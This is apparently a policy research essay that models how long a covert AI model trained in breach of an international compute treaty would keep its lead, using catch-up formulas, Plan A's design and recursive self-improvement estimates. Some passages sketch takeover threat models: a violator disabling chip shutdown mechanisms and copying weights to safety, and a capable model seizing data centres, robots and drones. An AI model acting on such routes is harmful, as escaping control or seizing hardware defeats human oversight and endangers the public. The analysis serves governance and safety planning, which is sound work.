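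Gundlach and colleagues then compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced, at different scales. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. If the trend held up to the compute budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the factor would be several hundred. The move to transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and the amount of training text together account for 88% of the efficiency gains in their reconstruction (measured in logarithms). Developers with small budgets benefited much less from both changes.

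The experiments were tiny, and Ho points out that the conclusions extrapolate from them by about five orders of magnitude. If the conclusions hold, an individual with a few chips might have to wait much longer than the formula suggests. A follower with 10^24 operations is better placed, because that budget is nearly 80 times the 2023 figure and should already capture most of the known gains.

A high r may be too optimistic even for this follower. Past gains came while the training compute of notable models grew about fourfold each year, so part of the measured progress may have depended on that growth. A follower whose compute stays at the limit would not get that part. Future methods might also help only in training runs above 10^24 operations.

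The choice of starting point can also mislead. Gundlach and colleagues study increasingly large transformers that use mixture of experts, a technique that activates only part of the model for each word. The efficiency advantage of these models appears to grow by 63% a year when they are compared with older LSTMs, but stays at a factor of two when they are compared with ordinary transformers. An illicit model would use recent methods, so the relevant rate is the one measured against recent methods, and progress since 2012 may be a poor guide to it.

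The most recent experiment found the lowest rate of efficiency improvement. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with typical public methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, using at most 10^19 operations. Efficiency improved by a factor of 1.57 a year. At that rate, a follower at the limit would need almost 14 years to reproduce the model. Patel and Han expect their small models to miss gains that appear at larger scale, and they did not study post-training. Their figure suggests that very small followers may take longer to catch up, but it should not replace the estimates made from full-sized models.

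Rates between 3 and 10 seem reasonable for the first follower to match a model that is still hidden, which puts a follower at the limit 2.7 to 5.7 years behind. If the model leaks or its developer sells access to it, followers can copy from it, so Scher's figure of 20 becomes more plausible, and at that rate the wait is about two years.

### Cheaper training also helps the leader

It is tempting to treat the replication time as the end of the violator's advantage. But the violator can use better methods too. Pilz and colleagues describe the results of rising efficiency as two effects. The "access effect" is that a given level of performance becomes affordable to more developers. The "performance effect" is that a given budget buys more performance. (They measure budgets in money and so include cheaper chips, but the argument is the same for methods alone.)

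One example compares a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual. As efficiency rises, the large investor reaches a new capability first, then the company, then the individual. By the time the individual has it, the large investor has moved on to something better.

The same happens with an illicit model if the violator keeps its chips. Suppose r = 6 and the violator trains a new model after two years. Methods are then 36 times as efficient, so the violator's 5 × 10^26 operations achieve what 1.8 × 10^28 would have achieved at the start, and a follower's 10^24 operations achieve what 3.6 × 10^25 would have. The first model has become easier to match, but the violator still has 500 times the follower's effective compute, so the follower is still three and a half years behind.

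The calculation assumes that both sides have the same methods. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this holds even in a normal market, where the largest developers hire the best researchers and increasingly keep their discoveries to themselves. A secret programme would have even more reason to hide its methods, and its researchers could read everything the lawful side published. But the programme might struggle to recruit, and researchers who left could take its methods with them.

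The performance effect loses its value on tasks where better performance no longer matters. For example, software for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further improvement brought little benefit. A violator that wants its model only for such a task gains little from a better one, and followers can catch up. In direct contests, even small improvements may matter. Pilz and colleagues give the example of automated trading, where being slightly faster than a rival can be worth a great deal. Some military uses may be similar.

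If the response to the breach deprives the violator of its chips, the violator can no longer train successors of comparable size. Only followers then keep benefiting as training requires less compute. In this case, the violator's advantage does end after the replication time, at least over followers that can also run the model on a comparable scale.

### Further violators below the limit

When training needs so little compute that a lawful follower can match the illicit model, anyone else with the same amount of compute can match it too. An agreement that still set its limit at 10^24 operations would then allow models as capable as the one it was meant to prevent, provided the inspectors approved them. Barnett concludes in *The Closing Window* that governments would have to lower the limit, and that they would eventually be unable to enforce it because small clusters outside the inspection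 system would be enough to train such models. If a single consumer graphics chip were enough, he thinks controlling compute would probably no longer work.

To preserve the original margin, the limit would have to fall by a factor of r every year. After two years, it would be 1.1 × 10^23 operations at r = 3. At r = 16 it would be 3.9 × 10^21, which is below the level at which the MIRI draft requires any approval. The last row of the table shows how long it takes for the compute needed to reproduce a model that once took 5 × 10^26 operations to fall to that level. This takes nearly ten years at r = 3, but 2.6 years at r = 60.

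These dates may come sooner, because developers will keep improving their methods before any agreement takes effect. Scher and colleagues expect that models trained at the limit will by then be more capable than today's models of the same scale, potentially much more so. They chose a low limit partly because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs.

A high r therefore shortens the time that only the first violator has the capability, but it also increases the number of actors who could use it for mass destruction.

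### What a ban on capability research does to r

The MIRI agreement would restrict research as well as compute, because better methods could keep making models more capable under any fixed compute limit. Whether compute limits alone would slow that research is disputed. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute was needed to develop them. Half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, or with no more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Barnett concludes that compute limits alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically.

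Gundlach and colleagues think limits on compute might slow algorithmic progress substantially. The best methods may look unimpressive in small experiments, so researchers without large computers could fail to recognise them. Barnett counts innovations without weighing them by their effect, so the two findings are compatible if most innovations take little compute to discover but contribute little, while a few that work well at large scale contribute most of the gain.

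A research ban lowers r more directly. As r approaches 1, ln(r) approaches zero and the replication time grows without bound. Ho's best guess for r without a ban is 10. If a ban cut it to 1.5, the wait for a follower at the limit would rise from 2.7 years to 15.3. At r = 1.2, it would be 34 years. If progress stopped altogether, a follower that stayed within the limit would never match the illicit model.

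It is unknown how close a ban would bring r to 1. The drafters would rely on legal prohibitions, interviews and whistleblowers to enforce it, but research that needs only eight chips is easy to hide. The ban's effect would also depend on what it covered. In Patel and Han's experiment, better data improved efficiency 12-fold over six years, while better model designs improved it only 3.7-fold. If larger models follow the same pattern, a ban that covered new designs but allowed better data would let much of the progress continue.

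A ban on research into cheaper ways to reach the same capability protects the first violator's exclusivity because it binds only those who obey it. The violator can continue its own research after lawful laboratories have stopped theirs. The ban also holds back other potential violators, who would otherwise benefit from published advances. It is therefore most valuable while nobody has an illicit model, and it has a real drawback once somebody does.

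How long a follower must wait depends on its compute budget. Followers at the limit would wait a year and a half even at r = 60, so the fall in training compute would come too late to help with a response measured in months. A follower with a budget of 10^26 operations would wait about eight months at r = 10 and four years at r = 1.5.

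## Adjusting the estimate when an agreement has frozen the lawful frontier

Both the intervals between public models and the estimates of falling training compute come from an industry in which nearly everyone was racing. An agreement that works freezes the lawful frontier, which sets p to zero, so an illicit model does not become obsolete. An analyst who applied the usual catch-up time of seven or eight months would predict that the illicit model's advantage had ended when it was still growing.

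### Racing, halted or restarted

Before choosing a value for p, the analyst has to establish what the lawful laboratories are doing when the breach is discovered and what they will do next. They may be racing, because the agreement has collapsed or never covered them, or they may have halted permanently. The gap formula handles both cases without modification.

They may also have halted and then restart in response to the breach. If the restart takes effect s months after discovery, the gap has grown to L + vs by then, and the lawful side closes it at p − v a month:

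time to parity = s + (L + vs) / (p − v)

Each month of delay before the restart postpones parity by p / (p − v) months, where p is the lawful side's speed after the restart and v is the violator's speed. This is more than a month if the violator is still advancing. The figures in the table are for a six-month lead and a lawful side that restarts at ordinary racing speed (p = 1).

| Restart after discovery | Gap at restart (v = 0.4) | Time to parity (v = 0.4) | Time to parity (v = 0) |
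|---|---|---|---|
| at once | 6 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| 3 months | 7.2 months | 15 months | 9 months |
| 6 months | 8.4 months | 20 months | 12 months |
| 12 months | 10.8 months | 30 months | 18 months |
| never | no restart | never | never |

L should be the gap to the best model in lawful use, not to the legal limit. Under MIRI's draft agreement, a training run of 2 × 10^24 operations would be illegal, but it would probably produce nothing better than models that predate the agreement. A violator that was behind when the frontier was frozen has no lead until it catches up. If investigators know roughly when the breach began, they can estimate L by working out how long catching up took.

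### How a violator reaches a frozen frontier

The economist Li Gan models this stage in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a preprint dated November 2026. A leader and a follower have both agreed to stop, and the follower secretly carries on. It makes progress through its own research and through diffusion, meaning that it picks up methods the leader has already developed:

follower's speed = a + δG

Here a is the speed of the follower's own research, G is the capability gap, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. The leader has stopped producing new methods, but the follower can go on learning the old ones. Because the leader stands still, the gap shrinks at exactly the follower's speed. Diffusion is fast while the gap is wide and fades as the gap closes, until only the follower's own research is left. If the gap is G₀ at the start, then after t months it is

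G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) e^(−δt) − a/δ

and it reaches zero after

catch-up time = ln(1 + δG₀/a) / δ

Suppose a follower is six months behind and was keeping pace with the leader until the halt, advancing one month of progress per month, with 0.2 of that from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion. Then a = 0.2, δ = 0.8 / 6 = 0.133, and the catch-up time is ln(5) / 0.133, or 12 months. The follower closes about four months of the gap in the first half of the year and the remaining two in the second half.

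This explains how a six-month lead can last 12 months, but it is not evidence that one would. Gan took both numbers from a forecasting group's published judgements and calculated how much diffusion they implied. With a catch-up time of 12 months, diffusion must supply about 80% of the follower's progress if the lead is six months, 94% if it is four, and 58% if it is eight. In a fuller version of the model, in which the follower's own research speeds up over time, the figure for a six-month lead is 81%. Nobody has measured the share that diffusion actually supplies.

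A follower that learns less from the leader catches up sooner, because its progress does not slow. With no diffusion, a follower that kept pace on half the leader's compute would close the six-month gap in 6.0 months. One with the same compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months, because it would have today's hardware, and the leader had less compute when it covered the same ground.

The same distinction determines how large a lead the violator has when the breach is discovered. After it draws level, it has nobody left to learn from and advances at speed a. Suppose the breach began 18 months before its discovery. In the worked example, the violator spent 12 of those months drawing level and gained 0.2 months of lead in each of the other six, so L is 1.2 months. If it had done all its own research and progressed at one month per month, it would have drawn level after six months and gained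 12 months of lead since. To estimate L, investigators therefore need to know how much the violator had been copying before the halt.

Better security at the leader's laboratories helps most against a violator that copies. In Gan's full model, halving diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9 months, while slowing the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5 months.

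A leader that slows down without halting can also stay ahead, provided it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In the calibrated model, that research runs at only 13% of the leader's full pace. A leader that gives about 0.9% of its compute to capability research, compared with 50% at full speed, is therefore never overtaken, though it has almost no margin left by the end. If it gave 5%, it could halt at any time and still have at least four and a half months before the follower caught up. A treaty that allowed a small lawful programme to continue would thus avoid the worst feature of a complete freeze, at least against a violator that depends on copying.

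### Hardware that accumulates during a pause

A pause in training need not stop data centre construction. In Gan's scenario, the stock of compute doubles every six months throughout the pause. Research speed grows with the square root of compute, so the pace that the hardware could support doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating later therefore catches up faster. After a year of compliance it needs 8.6 months instead of 12, even though the capability gap that the parties can see has not changed.

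A fixed deadline for detecting breaches can fail for this reason. An agreement that required inspectors to find any breach within a year would seem adequate at the start. But if the follower began to cheat in month 12 and the inspectors noticed ten months later, they would have met the deadline, but the follower would have drawn level six weeks earlier.

Long agreements may also bring the parties closer together. If everyone may advance to a common ceiling and nobody may pass it, the laggards catch up while the leaders wait. Between equals, a cheat moves ahead on the first day, so what matters is how long it needs to build a decisive lead. Let Δ be that lead, in months of full-speed progress from the start of the pause, and let d be the number of months the pause has lasted when the cheating begins. Then

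window = ln[1 + (e^(γΔ) − 1) e^(−γd)] / γ

where γ is the monthly growth rate of research capacity, equal to ln(2) / 12 if capacity doubles every year. Take a decisive lead of 12 months and a breach that begins in month 12. The first exponential is then 2 and the second is one half, so the window is 12 × ln(1.5) / ln(2), or 7.0 months. The violator needs seven months to do what would have taken a year at the start. The table compares the cases.

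| Violator's position | Breach on day one | Breach after 12 months | Breach after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months behind, learns mostly from the leader | 12.0 months | 8.6 months | 5.7 months |
| Six months behind, own research only, half the leader's compute | 6.0 months | 3.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Six months behind, own research only, equal compute | 4.4 months | 2.4 months | 1.2 months |
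| Level with its rival, needs a 12-month lead | 12.0 months | 7.0 months | 3.9 months |
| Level with its rival, needs a 6-month lead | 6.0 months | 3.3 months | 1.7 months |

These numbers illustrate a mechanism and should not be treated as measurements in an estimate. *Agreements Have a Clock* is a new preprint, and Gan describes its inputs as a scenario. The scenario assumes that, at full speed, AI systems take 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human experts in every field. The growth of compute affects the catch-up time far more than this assumption does. Doubling the 18 months to 36 hardly changes the catch-up time after a two-year pause, which is then 5.8 months.

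Catch-up time also depends on who can use the new hardware. In the model, the violator's research capacity grows along with everyone else's, which fits a government that could divert its own declared data centres. A hidden programme limited to the chips it concealed at the outset would gain little from the new hardware, so its catch-up time would shrink more slowly or not at all.

### What a restart can achieve

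The lawful side can use the accumulated hardware too. It gets no help from diffusion while the illicit model stays secret, so the formula for equals also applies to it, with Δ as the lead it has to make up. After a one-year pause, it could match a model six months ahead in 3.3 months, which makes p about 1.8 in the gap formula. After a two-year pause, it would need 1.7 months, and p would be about 3.5.

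Raising p from 1 to 1.8 cuts the time to parity from 15 months to about eight in the earlier example, which had a six-month lead, a violator at v = 0.4 and a restart three months after discovery. These values of p apply only if the lawful side still has its engineers and can switch its chips from other work to training without delay, and if v has not risen in the meantime. If the violator's hardware has also quadrupled, that partly offsets the lawful side's advantage from restarting with more chips.

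Gan emphasizes that the leader can be overtaken, but also reports a case in which an overtaken leader is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human experts in every field. In this case, the follower cheats from the first day, and the leader notices nothing and restarts only after a planned pause of 36 months. The follower passes the frozen frontier after a year, but the leader reaches expert-surpassing AI first, in month 39.6. By month 36 the leader's research capacity has grown eightfold, so it covers in under four months what would have taken 18 at the start. The follower has lost the benefit of diffusion and has been moving at a fraction of that speed.

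Whether this is reassuring depends on what the follower does during its two years in the lead. If only the final position matters, the breach achieved nothing. But if the follower can use a temporary lead to disable a rival's deterrent or seize territory, the leader's later recovery may come too late. In analyzing the agreement, Gan assumes that passing the frontier is enough to win a strategic position, but acknowledges that the physical model does not establish this. Analysts have to judge separately, for each action the follower might take, whether a temporary lead is enough.

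A restart also has to be something a government would choose. It means giving up the safety that the pause was buying. Gan treats the threat to restart as credible only if

(chance of surviving the race) × (value of the position regained) > extra development cost + (added risk of catastrophe) × (value of survival itself)

With illustrative values, including a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race, the left side is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The right side is 0.6 for development plus 0.2 for the added risk, or 0.8, so the government restarts. But in the paper's physical scenario, the chance of catastrophe in a race is 80%. The left side then falls to 0.4, less than the 0.6 for development alone, so the government would rather stay behind than race. A violator that understood this would have no reason to fear discovery.

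Safety research during the pause can restore the threat to resume racing by making a race easier to survive. In the harsher scenario, restarting becomes worthwhile after about six months. The lawful side may therefore be least willing to race in response to a breach that occurs in the first months of an agreement, even though it has lost the least ground at that point.

Even with a credible threat in place, a breach may well be discovered too late. In Gan's example, compliance becomes the better choice once inspectors have a 32% chance of catching a breach within the window. At that detection rate, somebody who cheats anyway has a 68% chance of not being caught in time. Governments should therefore expect to face completed breaches even when monitoring is good enough to deter a calculating rival.

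Shorter windows require more monitoring, and such an agreement stops being worth having once monitoring costs more than the parties gain from cooperating. In the main example, this happens in month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring delays it to month 31.8, and committing both sides to equal safety research delays it to month 25.5. If the restart takes two months to organise, it happens earlier, in month 10.9. Gan has no evidence for the values that governments place on survival and control, so the direction of these changes is more informative than the dates.

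### Plan A and its idle hardware

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose judgements Gan used, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year scenario that it recommends rather than predicts. The scenario describes an agreement in unusual detail, which makes it useful for testing these ideas. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the design in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

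The United States and China first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. They then locate the existing chips, except for a small share that a cheat might hide, and move them to data centres that both countries can audit. Existing companies keep training models there, under a capability ceiling that rises at the same time for everyone. In the mid-2030s the two governments stop at systems about as able as the best human experts and spend several years using them to work out how to make more advanced systems safe. Superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, follows around 2040.

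In the gap formula, p is positive but below 1 until the mid-2030s, zero for about five years, and then positive again. An illicit model just above the ceiling would become obsolete on schedule in the early years but keep its advantage during the stop. Alexander gives several reasons for not stopping longer. One is that arms agreements tend to break down. New START expired in 2026 after Russia and the United States fell out over Ukraine, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Another is that any hidden project keeps working while the others wait.

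Plan A raises capability mostly by adding hardware and holds back progress in methods. Researchers must publish their methods, and a joint body decides which ones are too dangerous to use. The AI Futures Project prefers hardware because methods, unlike data centres, leak to hidden projects. It also expects compulsory publication to reduce what companies spend on finding new methods, since competitors could copy them at once. By 2040 the lawful side would have an enormous stock of chips, much of which it could switch to research if somebody broke the agreement.

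In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, Tom Davidson considers that stock a danger. He compares building it up to a city stopping a fire at its gates and then filling its streets with dry wood. On his reading of the plan, compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. By the plan's estimate, ten times as much compute makes a runaway acceleration of AI research about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the acceleration would therefore be 25 times as fast as without the plan, and if it collapsed in 2040, about 600 times as fast. A process that might have lasted a year could take two weeks in 2033 or less than a day in 2040.

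A country that broke the agreement could immediately use every published technique that the joint body had banned. More countries and companies would also have enough hardware to try.

Davidson's multipliers are probably too high. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that some research takes a fixed amount of time whatever the hardware, such as an experiment that needs a week to show a result even with a thousand times as many chips. Gan's assumption about compute also gives lower figures. If research speeds up with the square root of compute, it would be ten times as fast in 2033 and 100 times as fast in 2040. But even the lowest of these figures would significantly change an estimate made in months, because at ten times the old pace, every undetected week adds more than two months to L. At 25 times, it adds nearly six.

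The lawful side would work at similar speeds if it had similar hardware, so a gap could also close in days. But inspectors would need just as long as before to confirm a breach, and governments just as long to decide how to respond. In the formula, s stays the same while p and v grow many times larger, and the gap that opens during s can become too large for any restart to matter.

Plan A relies on both a restart and what it calls mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and American chips would stop working without regular encrypted messages from China. Chinese data centres would be in Canada under the same arrangement, with the roles reversed.

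Davidson doubts that this would work fast enough. If a breach takes several days to detect, it may be over by then, or the violator may have copied its weights and methods to safety. It could also have disabled the shutdown mechanism and prepared troops to defend the data centres. His greatest doubt is whether a government would be willing to carry out the destruction that the plan requires, since the fear of retaliation that makes nuclear deterrence work would also discourage this attack. To prevent rapid rebuilding, the government would also have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could replace them, which by then would make up most of the economy.

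Destroying data centres could widen the gap it was meant to close. Plan A lets countries keep some chips in storage, in proportion to what they owned before the deal. Davidson calculates that China would have about half as much compute as the United States in 2040, but only a tenth as much if both lost their data centres. If the United States were the violator, China's best-known response would reduce its own p more than it reduced v, so China might prefer to keep its chips and race.

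Davidson would instead freeze hardware and let capability rise slowly through better methods. If development restarted or someone breached the agreement, progress would then begin at roughly the old racing pace, which would give governments more time. He concedes that methods are more likely than data centres to leak to a hidden project, and that systems built through new methods may be harder to supervise than larger versions of familiar ones. Leaks would do less harm if lawful laboratories favoured methods that only work at large scale, which Gundlach and colleagues found were the source of most past gains.

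He is unsure which approach is safer overall. His argument for starting with frozen hardware is that governments could easily add chips later but would be very reluctant to destroy chips they had already built. That seems right, but it concerns which agreement to choose. By the time somebody has to contain an illicit model, it is already settled whether the hardware exists, and the first thing to establish is whether the violator can use it.

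### If the chips no longer exist

One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why governments with so much political will would not go further and dismantle the whole supply chain by destroying most existing AI chips, the chip factories, and the lithography machines that print the circuits. If the agreement later failed, the commenter expected that rebuilding the industry and training advanced models again would take 10 to 20 years.

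In a reply, the Project accepted that the idea might be as good as Plan A or better, but pointed out that it makes a small covert project more important. A hidden site with 100,000 chips gives its owner little advantage when the lawful side has vastly more. After dismantling, the hidden chips could be among the last advanced chips in the world. In the reply's example, it is 2040, negotiations over a restart are going nowhere, and the hidden project has cut the compute it needs by a factor of 10 or 100. A few more years might be enough for it to automate AI research.

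The gap formula supports this concern. If the lawful side needs ten years to rebuild, s is 120 months. In that time, a violator that progressed at 5% of the old racing pace would add six months to its lead. The lawful side could not shorten the wait, and it would have no spare hardware to close the gap quickly afterwards.

The commenter answered that a covert project would struggle to last that long. AI chips probably wear out after about five years of heavy use, so a project that couldn't replace them would gradually stop. The commenter also put the chance that spies would discover it at over 70%, and thought governments that had just blown up their own factories would not hesitate to bomb it. More importantly, a clever model needs hardware to act through. In Plan A's world, it could try to take over some of the existing data centres, robots and drones. In a world without them, it would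 have to build its own, which takes time and is hard to hide.

Both arguments can be right, because they concern different parts of the estimate. Dismantling makes the lead last longer but harder to convert into power over others. The Project replied that the net effect is not obvious either way. A government that has just discovered a finished model in such a world could not realistically catch up in time, so it would have to find the violator's remaining chips or block the particular uses that would make the model decisive.

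## Allowing for a model that speeds up work on its successors

The examples so far use a fixed value, such as 0.4, for the violator's pace, v, but an illicit model could raise it. Much of AI research consists of writing code, running experiments and deciding what to try next, and a capable enough model can do some or all of that work. The violator would then advance faster than its staff and chips would normally allow. If v rose above p, the lead would grow instead of decaying.

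### A rule for the violator's pace

A simple rule covers the main influences:

v = s × f^ε

Here s is how many times faster research goes with the illicit model than with the models the lawful side uses. The violator's research hardware, as a share of what the lawful side uses to race at p = 1, is f. The exponent ε is the return to hardware. At ε = 1, half the chips give half the speed, while at ε = 0.5, a quarter of the chips give half the speed. Like the gap formula, the rule is a simplification made for this estimate, and nobody has tested it.

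Suppose the violator has a twentieth of the lawful side's hardware (f = 0.05) and ε is 0.5. Then f^ε is 0.22, so without a speed-up, a six-month lead would last 7.7 months against a lawful side racing at p = 1. With s = 2 it would last 10.9 months, and with s = 4 nearly five years. If s were above about 4.5, the lead would grow. The table gives this break-even value of s for other cases.

| Violator's hardware share (f) | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.7 | ε = 1 |
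|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 8.1 | 20 |
| 0.005 | 4.9 | 14 | 41 | 200 |

The break-even values matter only once the lawful side restarts, since at p = 0 the lead grows at any s.

The speed-up, s, has to be measured relative to research done with lawful models, because the lawful side has AI models too. If lawful models make research twice as fast as unaided work, and the illicit model would make it three times as fast, s is 1.5.

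The hardware share can also change quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year. A lawful side that is racing might add chips at that rate, while a violator in hiding or under sanctions might add none. The violator's share would then fall from 0.05 to 0.015 within a year, and the break-even speed-up at ε = 0.5 would rise from 4.5 to 8.1.

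The rule does not account for differences in staff. A secret team of a hundred cannot match the ideas and judgement of a laboratory with thousands of staff unless the model makes up the difference, so s could start below 1 for a small team.

### How far hardware limits research

The available values of ε are based more on assumptions than on measurements. Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of compute, which sets ε at 0.5. Plan A estimates that ten times the compute makes an acceleration five times as fast, which implies an ε of 0.7.

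Laboratory budgets suggest a similar figure. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a laboratory divides its money efficiently, 1% more of an input raises research effort by 1% times that input's share of spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training frontier models. If hardware accounts for most of the rest, ε is about two-thirds, and a violator at f = 0.05 would need a speed-up of 7.4 to hold its lead.

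These figures describe laboratories near their present size. Whether they hold for a laboratory with a twentieth of the chips depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments. That is the main disagreement about a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve their own software so fast that progress accelerates without more chips.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined this scenario in a 2025 report for Forethought. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) uses their estimate that automating AI research could make software progress three to six times as fast. With s in that range, a violator with f = 0.05 would advance at 0.67 to 1.3 when ε is 0.5, so its lead might decay or grow. When ε is 0.7, it would advance at 0.37 to 0.74, so its lead would decay across the whole range.

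The objection is that AI researchers would end up waiting for the same machines. If every advance took a fixed number of experiments of a fixed size, a violator with a twentieth of the hardware could never exceed v = 0.05, however capable its model was. Experiments do use a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs. But this doesn't show how much progress OpenAI would have lost with fewer experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how well researchers can substitute for chips, using changes in the relative prices of the two, but their results were inconclusive.

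Laboratories could get better evidence by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option, also proposed by Cunningham and colleagues, is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The return to hardware should rise as AI takes over more of the research, because AI researchers, unlike human ones, need chips to run. If a violator has fully automated its research and has a twentieth of the hardware, it can run only a twentieth as many researchers and a twentieth as many experiments. That would push ε towards 1, though it would remain lower to the extent that large programmes duplicate work.

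Fixed hardware might also stop progress altogether. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable past methods worked best at large scale. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version:

capability = min(A, T) × T

T is training compute and A is the quality of the methods. Once A exceeds T, better methods achieve nothing until compute grows. But the finding has another possible explanation. Developers may have found methods suited to large scale because they were scaling up. A violator that could not get more chips would have a strong reason to look for methods suited to fixed hardware, and might find them.

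### What AI adds to AI research today

Nobody has published a reliable measurement of s for a whole laboratory, and most of the evidence comes from the companies that sell the models. In a May 2026 survey by METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Staff surveyed for Anthropic's system card on Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, reported about a fourfold speed-up. Cunningham and colleagues think that figure is very likely too high. An influential study of experienced software developers in early 2025 found that AI made them less productive.

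Anthropic also reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, and a comparison of research decisions is better evidence. In April 2026, Mythos Preview's choices beat human researchers' choices 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. On benchmarks of AI research, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging.

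OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests that OpenAI finds the models far more useful than before, but it doesn't measure how much they speed up its research.

Speeding up the tasks that people do speeds up research as a whole by less, because research also needs chips. If human work contributes a third of research effort, making it four times as productive multiplies the total by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. By the same calculation, METR's range of 1.4 to 2 becomes 1.1 to 1.3. These factors compare research with AI to research without it, whereas s measures an illicit model's advantage over lawful models. That advantage would be smaller unless the illicit model was far ahead of them.

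### Whether the acceleration would sustain itself

A one-off speed-up raises v to a new level. The more serious possibility is that each improved model speeds up research enough to produce the next improvement sooner, so that v keeps rising. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration if it happens without any growth in staff or compute. Their condition therefore fits a violator that has to make do with the chips it has:

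(return to research) × (gain in research effort per unit of capability) × (gain in capability from better methods) > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both roughly triple each year, so the ratio is 1. For the last term, they estimate that the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 6.5 points when efficiency grows by a factor of 2.7. Progress therefore sustains itself if each additional point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research more than about 15% more productive.

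The actual gain seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. If AI now makes them four times as productive, the average gain is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is probably too weak now but getting stronger.

That conclusion depends heavily on the return to research. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is Ho's more recent best guess, and research effort still triples, the return is 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%. The 9% gain would then be enough. But research effort has probably also grown faster since laboratories started using AI agents heavily, which would raise the threshold again. The gain is also uncertain, because it rests on a self-reported speed-up and on the score of a different model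 from the one the system card describes. If human work is only a third of research effort, the same calculation gives about 3% per point.

Even an acceleration that has begun may be brief. Suppose training a model requires two equally expensive processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Eliminating the cost of that process would only halve the cost of training. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in programming and mathematics. They think an acceleration in these narrow skills is more likely in the near term than one across all capabilities. A narrow acceleration might be enough for a violator that wants a better hacking model.

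In August 2025, experts gave a median probability of 20% that effective compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records, gave 8%. These forecasts predate much of the evidence above.

Investigators could not settle this by watching how fast the violator progressed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a theoretical model with a number, similar to an epidemic's reproduction number, that compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, improvements build on one another from one development cycle to the next. In this model, an AI programme's number can rise above 1 before any acceleration is visible, and a programme can also progress rapidly without its number exceeding 1.

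### How large a lead would have to be to grow

The gain per point also lets us estimate s from the lead. The frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a model six months ahead is 7 points ahead. At 9% per point, its speed-up over lawful models is 1.09^7, or 1.8. With f = 0.05 and ε = 0.5, v is 0.41, almost the same as in the earlier examples.

As the lead shrinks, so does the speed-up, and the lawful side catches up sooner than a fixed v would suggest. For a lawful side at p = 1, the calculation is

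time to parity = ln[(1 − a) / (e^(−kL) − a)] / k

where a = f^ε and k is the growth of the speed-up per month of lead, here (14/12) × ln(1.09) = 0.10. If e^(−kL) is no greater than a, parity never comes. The table uses f = 0.05 and ε = 0.5.

| Lead at restart | Speed-up at 9% per point | Time to parity at 9% per point | Time to parity at 15% per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 | 4.1 months | 4.2 months |
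| 6 months | 1.8 | 8.7 months | 10 months |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 23 months | never |
| 18 months | 6.1 | never | never |

A lead grows if it is longer than ε × ln(1/f) / k. This critical lead is about 15 months at 9% per point and nine months at 15%. At 3%, it would be more than three and a half years.

The critical lead also depends on how much hardware the violator has. At 9% per point, the critical lead is only seven months if the violator has a quarter of the lawful side's hardware instead of a twentieth, so a violator with that much hardware and a ten-month lead would be pulling away. If the response cut its hardware to a twentieth of the lawful side's, v would fall from about 1.4 to 0.6, and the lead would start to shrink.

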